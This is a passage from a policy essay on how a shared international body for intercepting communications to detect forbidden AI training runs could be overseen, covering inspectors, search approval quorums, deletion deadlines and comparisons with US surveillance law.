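Independent inspectors could check every search if their positions were more secure than those on the American oversight board. Several states should appoint them for fixed terms, no single government should be able to dismiss them, and searches should stop automatically if the inspectors lose their quorum. The unlogged searches in the United States suggest that the computer should also record every time an analyst calls up someone's messages, so that nobody can avoid inspection by calling a search a filter.

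Joint control would require several members to approve a search. If any three of five members could approve one, three governments would have to collude to misuse the system, and three would have to refuse a search to protect an offender. Under a unanimity rule, a single government could shield its own laboratory. Everyone who approves a search also learns whom it concerns, so requiring more approvals increases the risk that someone will warn the suspect.

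Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests a possible way round this, since a secure enough AI system could examine sensitive information for several parties without disclosing it more widely. It might search the pooled intercepts and report only whether they contained signs of a forbidden run. But the members would have to trust whoever built the system, and after the Mythos tests they would want strong evidence that no other AI could break into it.

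Deletion rules limit what thieves can steal and what later governments can misuse, if the rules set deadlines. In April 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and promised to delete the old ones "as soon as practicable". The Strasbourg judges thought the NSA might still have held some that November. A fixed limit would be clearer, such as 30 days for anything no analyst had flagged. Flagged messages are harder to set a limit for, because a state accused of a breach may need them for its defence. The body could lock them away until the dispute was over and then destroy them.

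### Whether the alternative is worse

Supporters can reply that governments will spy on AI laboratories with or without a shared body, and under fewer rules without one. In the United States, for example, two senior Republican senators urged the administration six days before Section 702 expired to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. American agencies also collect intelligence abroad under an older order, Executive Order 12333. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told the Strasbourg court that no judge supervises that collection and no official report discloses its scope. A shared body with published rules, recorded searches and a tribunal would be an improvement on this.

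A shared body would raise standards only for the spying that passed through it. National agencies would still collect intelligence for themselves, and the body would give them one more reason to do so. To raise their standards too, it would have to refuse material that members had gathered improperly, and the European Court of Human Rights' rule that states may share only lawfully collected intercepts is a precedent. Refusing such material would give governments that wanted their evidence to count an incentive to follow the rules, though they could still send the acceptable part and keep the rest.

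Such a rule might also exclude the United States, the largest contributor. Two rights groups told the Strasbourg court that American interception of foreigners would fail the Convention's tests. If the body's tribunal agreed, its members would have to choose between lowering their standards and losing most of their intelligence.
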